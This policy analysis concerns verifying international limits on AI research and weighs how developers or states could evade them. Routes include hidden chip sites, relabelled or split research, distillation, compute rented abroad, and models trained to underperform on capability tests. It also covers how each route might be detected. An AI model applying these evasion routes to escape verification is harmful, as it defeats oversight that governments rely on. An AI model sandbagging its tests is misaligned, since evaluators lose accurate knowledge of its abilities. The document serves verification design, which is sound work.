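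Twelve hours is long enough to delete files or drive away a cluster of 16 chips, but not to empty a hall of several thousand. Challenge inspections are therefore most useful against medium-sized and large hidden sites, where the unregistered chips are themselves the violation. Obstructing inspectors can also expose what a country is hiding. In June 1991, guards at an Iraqi military base kept inspectors out and fired warning shots while trucks left with enrichment equipment. The inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraq soon had to admit to its enrichment programme.

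### When AI agents replace the staff

All these methods become less effective against hidden projects as AI agents take over research. Besides GPT-4's 287 contributors, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If ten people with AI agents could do the work of 100, and each person had a 1% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the yearly chance of exposure would fall from 63% to just under 10%. To offset this drop, each of the ten would have to be about ten times as likely to report the project. They would probably be less likely to, because ten completely loyal people are easier to find than 100. There would also be fewer experts to interview, and no sudden gap in journal publications.

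Automated AI research would still involve some people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions leaders, the workers who build and maintain data centres, and staff who supervise the AI systems. A maintenance technician may not know what the chips are computing. The technician could still expose an unregistered cluster by reporting the building, but would be a poor witness to a breach of a use restriction or a capability cap.

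On the other hand, an inspector could record everything an AI agent reads and writes, which would be hard to justify with human researchers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also raises the possibility of "AI whistleblowers". Developers would have to train AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Someone would have to remove this training before using the agent in a secret project, and that person could become a witness. However, fine-tuning a model takes only a few people, so this adds few potential witnesses. The agents would also sometimes report legal work by mistake.

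Close monitoring helps only where the verifier has access to the chips. At a declared company, complete logs of what AI agents did could well be better evidence than the memories of the employees the agents replaced. In a covert project, however, the violators control the logs. Automation may therefore make declared developers easier to check but hidden projects harder to find.

### Privacy, repression and leaked secrets

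Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk. Other measures on his list carry more, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure workplaces that ban personal devices. Many companies and government agencies already use similar measures, but letting outside inspectors oversee the monitoring would be new.

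An authoritarian government could search a critic's home on the pretext of looking for banned AI research, and a vague definition of such research would make this easier. Democracies can also harm innocent scientists. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to stop economic espionage, but several of its cases against academics collapsed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against one MIT professor a year after his arrest. Precise rules and independent judges would reduce the danger, but they would also slow searches that depend on speed.

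Harack and colleagues add that permanent monitoring of key researchers might not achieve its purpose, because the verifier would know a great deal about the people on its list but couldn't prove that nobody else was doing the research. The collected data would also be a very valuable target for spies. These are strong arguments against monitoring everyone's activities, but not against asking selected people a few questions.

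States worry about their secrets for similar reasons. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that they would expose his security apparatus to foreign attack. His fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

Visits to data centres should be less sensitive. Harack and colleagues think an inspector would see little beyond what they came to check, which is the building's layout, the hardware and its connections. They advise states to keep AI chips away from weapons and other military secrets so that inspections remain possible. Code and experiment logs reveal more, but they could be examined by AI auditors, whose memory can be wiped afterwards, unlike a human inspector's. Interviews are the hardest to limit to what an inspector needs to know, because a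 researcher who can say whether a project is legal usually also knows how it works.

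## Which evasions leave physical traces

Whether an evasion leaves physical traces usually depends on whether the developer hides chips or misuses chips the verifier already knows about. Hidden chips leave physical evidence, and larger sites leave more of it. Misuse of known chips leaves little or none, because a chip working on a forbidden task looks much like one working on a permitted task. An inspector who finds 1,000 chips in a warehouse still needs logs, code or a witness to find out what they compute.

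*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images only as a supplement to its six main methods, which are built-in chip security, two kinds of monitoring device, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

### How much measurements can show about use

Satellite images can show a building with unusual cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could use them to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and think the verifier may even confuse data centres with other industrial buildings.

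An electricity meter measures a building's total power draw, which limits how much its chips can compute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares this with economists' use of energy data to question China's reported growth. Energy use can suggest that a country's output figures are too high, but it can't show what the factories made. Likewise, a data centre's power draw can suggest that its reported computing is wrong, but it can't show what the chips computed. According to the paper, such coarse measurements would probably reveal only large violations.

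Faster meters can distinguish some kinds of work. But the meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated detects training only by its rhythm, so any other load with a similar rhythm also triggers it.

A probe on a single chip's power supply gives much better data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a monitor compared a chip's current with earlier recordings of the declared work. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the experiment used one chip, a tiny model and an operator who did not adapt to the monitor. The method also needs clean reference recordings, because contaminated ones can make it miss training without any warning.

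Even a perfect version of these methods would not find AI research agents, because their work is inference, like that of a model serving customers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that power meters and bandwidth monitors can be used to confirm their own readings but not what is being computed. Future chips might make it possible to confirm that too, but expert estimates for developing hardware that rival states could use this way range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Until such hardware exists, a verifier who wants to know what agents on declared chips are working on has to rely on records and people.

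A rule can sometimes remove the need to prove how chips were used by making their existence the violation, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does for unregistered clusters. Under such a rule, a hidden site is hard to find but easy to prove illegal once found. Misuse at a declared site is harder to prove, even though inspectors know where the site is. Rahman adds that searching one hidden site can produce evidence about the wider operation, so a physical trace may still lead to proof of use.

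### The routes compared

In the table, "measured" means an entry comes from an experiment or a documented case, and "modelled" means it comes from a simulation or calculation. All other entries are judgements.

| Route | Limit evaded | Least equipment | Physical trace | Record trace | Human trace | Likeliest innocent explanation | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or fine-tuning a model | Capability cap | 16 H100s for 26 minutes (measured) | Almost none (modelled) | Queries to a stronger model (measured); training logs | A few engineers | Routine work for customers | Model provider, auditor |
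| Underperforming in tests | Capability cap | No extra chips; 180 training steps (measured) | None | A short training run; large gains after fine-tuning (measured) | A few engineers | Safety training or research | Auditor with access to the weights |
| Splitting research into permitted tasks | Use restriction | No extra chips | None | Sessions that fit together (measured for other misuse) | Whoever plans and combines the work | Ordinary programming | Model provider, auditor |
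| Relabelling research | Use restriction | No extra chips | None | Work that moves between categories (measured for taxes) | Most of the team | A genuine second purpose | Auditor, colleagues |
| Misreporting declared chips | Compute cap | No extra chips | 2% more power if 5% of chips switch to training (modelled) | Chip time without customers (modelled) | Engineers, accountants | Technical faults | Auditor, verifier with a power meter |
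| Renting abroad | Compute cap | No chips of its own | A legal data centre | Contracts, payments, logins (measured) | Brokers, provider's staff | Chip shortage at home | Provider, banks, host state |
| Small undeclared cluster | Any | Up to 16 H100s | Up to 24 kW (modelled) | Chip purchase | A handful of people | Anyone may own one | Chip seller, insiders |
| Larger hidden site | Any | Hundreds of H100s | Satellites reliable above 10 MW (measured) | Chip purchases, electricity bills | Builders, technicians, researchers | A hospital, hotel or factory | Chip seller, utility, intelligence services |
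| Network of small sites | Compute cap on training | 32 H100s at two sites (modelled) | Up to 24 kW per site (modelled) | Chip purchases | Grows with the number of sites | Unrelated small clusters | Chip seller, insiders |

The measured entries deserve some caution. The satellite figure rests on Joshua Clymer's classifier alone, the sandbagging figures come from models far smaller than frontier models, and the tax data concern Chinese manufacturers. No entry comes from a real violation of a limit on AI research.

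Task splitting, relabelling and underperformance leave no traces that a physical inspection could find, and fine-tuning leaves almost none. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 300 H100-hours and uses about 450 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as an average American home uses in two weeks. A site with 100,000 chips has 8,000 times that much chip time available every day.

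A probe on each chip might still detect the fine-tuning. The hardest case to detect in Gargiulo's tests was a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small share of a model's weights, mixed with inference. A classifier that had not seen this disguise before caught it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time with an extra rule. The tested disguises slowed training by 28–69%, but that would matter little to a developer in such a short run. Detecting the fine-tuning also wouldn't prove that anyone had broken the capability cap, because companies fine-tune models for lawful purposes every day.

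An auditor could see most of the evasions at declared sites but hardly any of the hidden ones. When chips are hidden, their seller is often in the best position to notice. Evasions also differ in how many people have to know about them. Relabelling leaves no physical trace, but most of the team will understand what the work is for. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on a small undeclared cluster leaves the least evidence, because it needs few people, little power and no queries to anyone else's model.

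### How many agents fit in a building

Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, report that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per chip, and Scher and Thiergart's estimate for 100,000 H100s works out at 1.3. The Colossus figure is the most favourable to a verifier, because a site with a given number of chips is easier to notice if it draws more power.

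The number of AI research agents that a chip can run is more uncertain. The earlier estimate for a cluster of 16 H100s assumed agents that use DeepSeek-V3 and write 50 tokens per second, on chips running at 5% of their rated speed. At that speed, each chip writes about 670 tokens per second. Agents also have to read code, logs and results, and if this takes half of the chip's time, about 335 tokens per second remain for writing, enough for 6.7 agents.

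| H100s | Power | Agents using a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 | Agents using a model ten times as large | Comparable ordinary load | Visible to published satellite methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kW | 110 | The model doesn't fit | 20 American homes | No |
| 150 | 225 kW | 1,000 | 100 | Two mid-sized businesses | No |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 6,700 | 670 | A hospital | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 67,000 | 6,700 | A small cryptocurrency mine | Yes, unless someone conceals it |
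| 200,000 | 300 MW | 1.3 million | 130,000 | Four average American cryptocurrency mines | Yes |

These agent counts could easily be wrong by a factor of three. At 2,000 tokens per second, the speed assumed earlier for the data centre with 100,000 chips, each chip could run three times as many agents. Limited memory could reduce the number. On 16 H100s, DeepSeek-V3's weights leave about 600 gigabytes free, or less than 6 gigabytes for each of 110 agents, which limits how much of its earlier work an agent can keep in context. A model ten times as large would need 84 H100s just to hold its weights at one byte per parameter. Depending on the model, 1,000 agents could also be worth far more or far less than 1,000 human researchers.

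Published remote-sensing methods work only at the upper end of this scale. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, a site at the 10-megawatt limit of Clymer's classifier could power about 6,700 chips and run 45,000 agents with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The four sites the classifier missed drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The largest could have powered about 2,100 H100s, enough for 14,000 agents.

Four missed sites are too few to establish a lower limit, but there is a physical reason to expect one in this range. Koopmanschap and Barten say the large cooling equipment that makes a data centre stand out is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. They think aircraft and drones would have much the same difficulty. These take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and a state can refuse to let them fly over it.

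Heat is another clue. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, whereas most buildings warm up and cool down.

Heat is a weaker clue when a data centre is under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* cites research in which satellites followed warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres. That plant had a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and released its heat at one point on the surface, whereas a data centre on the seabed would be far smaller and would release its heat at depth. According to the paper, satellites are better suited to spotting the construction and installation work.

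Agents need few chips, but their experiments can need many more. An experiment of 10^21 FLOP takes about 700 H100-hours. If 1,000 agents shared 150 chips and used them only for experiments, they could complete about five a day, or one per agent every 200 days. For every agent to run one experiment a month, the project would need almost 1,000 additional chips, which would raise its power draw from 225 kilowatts to about 1.7 megawatts.

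The share of chips that *Introducing Plan A* estimates would stay hidden comes to about 300,000 of today's chips, enough for more than 250 projects of that size.

### A developer that wants 1,000 covert agents

Suppose the company with 100,000 H100s in one declared data centre wants 1,000 agents to do forbidden research using its best model, which is ten times as large as DeepSeek-V3. The agents need about 1,500 chips, and one experiment per agent each month takes another 1,000, for a total of 2.5% of the company's chips. An auditor works at the site and has access to its records.

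#### Under the nine-month age rule

The company is already allowed to run 1,000 agents on a nine-month-old model, so it needs to cheat only if it wants to use its newest one. The cheapest way is to use the newest model for the research and describe the work as exempt testing, which requires no training or extra chips.

An auditor would most likely discover research disguised as model testing in the session logs. A thousand agents would write about 4.3 billion tokens a day, and few testing programmes need that many agents around the clock. The volume alone would justify asking for the test results, which a real testing programme could produce. A disguised research programme would instead have new training methods and experiments that tested no particular model.

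If the auditor began to review everything the newest model did, the company could distil that model into the permitted one. Training a model of this size on a billion tokens takes about 1,600 H100-hours, which is just over an hour on 1,500 chips and costs less than $5,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The session logs would then show only a permitted model at work. But the permitted model's weights would have changed, so comparing them with the registered fingerprint would expose the substitution.

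If the verifier could reliably check fingerprints, the company would probably fall back on legal methods, such as giving the old model better tools and more attempts at each problem. A hidden site with 2,500 chips would cost about $126 million at Rahman's prices, and the company would have to move its most valuable model there. It would be spending a lot of money and taking a lot of legal risk for a lead of at most nine months.

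If the limit were a cap on test scores, the company could instead start by training its newest model to underperform, which would also leave no physical trace. The verifier's best chance of discovering this would be to fine-tune the model and test it again.

#### Under a use restriction

Under this limit, the company may use its newest model, but not for research on the forbidden topics. The easiest way to evade it is to label the project "product engineering". The agents can then work on the whole problem without causing any unusual chip activity.

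The people who direct the agents would know what the work was for, and any of them could report it. If nobody did, the most likely time to discover the research would be during the company's next large training run, when an inspector could find a new method in the code. By then the research might have been going on for months. The inspector could use earlier records to find out when it started, but the company would keep what it had learned.

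If project registration and code review made the false label too risky, the company could split the research into permitted tasks, but it would lose much of the agents' help with planning. A thousand agents would also produce a lot of evidence. If each started one session an hour, a monitor that flagged only 1% of the 24,000 daily sessions would raise 240 flags a day. Legal machine learning work might raise just as many, so the inspector would still have to read the assembled code.

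If that route were closed too, the company's remaining option would be to use undeclared chips. It could avoid moving its best model by using an open-weight model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which would reduce the project to about 1,100 chips, costing around $56 million and drawing 1.7 megawatts. Using undeclared chips is the first option under the use restriction that leaves a physical trace, but the site would be smaller than the largest one Clymer's classifier missed.

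The chip purchase would be easier to notice than the building. Scher suggests sting operations against chip owners willing to sell or rent to covert projects. A company that had to buy from strangers could never be sure that the seller wasn't working for the police.

Rewards could encourage the seller's employees to report a suspicious order. Rahman describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill passed by the US Senate that would pay people who report violations of chip export rules. Rahman would like a similar programme for unauthorised training. To catch this company, it would also have to cover undeclared inference.

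#### Under a compute cap

Which evasions leave physical traces depends on the kind of cap. The fixed training limits in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would not alone stop AI research agents, because the agents' own work is inference and their experiments are too small to need approval.

The share rule proposed by AI Futures Project does limit the company, which may use only 5,000 of its chips to improve capabilities. The covert project needs 2,500 more, and the easiest way to get them is to falsely report them as serving customers.

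A power meter would be almost useless against this evasion. Only the 1,000 chips used for experiments would draw more power than chips that serve customers. Based on the earlier power figures for this data centre, the site's total power draw would rise by 0.4%, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in customer demand.

The accounts would show that 3.6% of the chips reported as serving customers had no customers, which could look like inefficiency. The job scheduler's records would reveal more, because someone in the company had to request those 2,500 chips and decide which jobs could use them.

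If the auditor checked every large job, the company could rent chips abroad. At $3 per chip-hour, renting 2,500 H100s would cost about $66 million a year. The company would also have to trust the providers with its best model. Its bank or one of the providers would probably be the first to notice.

A shared register of customers would also make it harder to rent under a false name. The company could then build a hidden site for its 2,500 chips, at almost twice the yearly cost of renting them. The site would draw about 3.8 megawatts. That is slightly more than the largest site Clymer's classifier missed, but much less than the 10 megawatts at which the classifier was reliable. A satellite might find the site, but investigators would have a better chance of tracing the $126 million.

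A state would probably try these routes in a different order. If it left 2,500 chips out of its declaration when an agreement began, it would not have to hide a new purchase or deceive an auditor. It could put the chips in a military data centre that already drew several times more power than the chips would need. A foreign satellite might photograph the building clearly without giving anyone a reason to suspect it.
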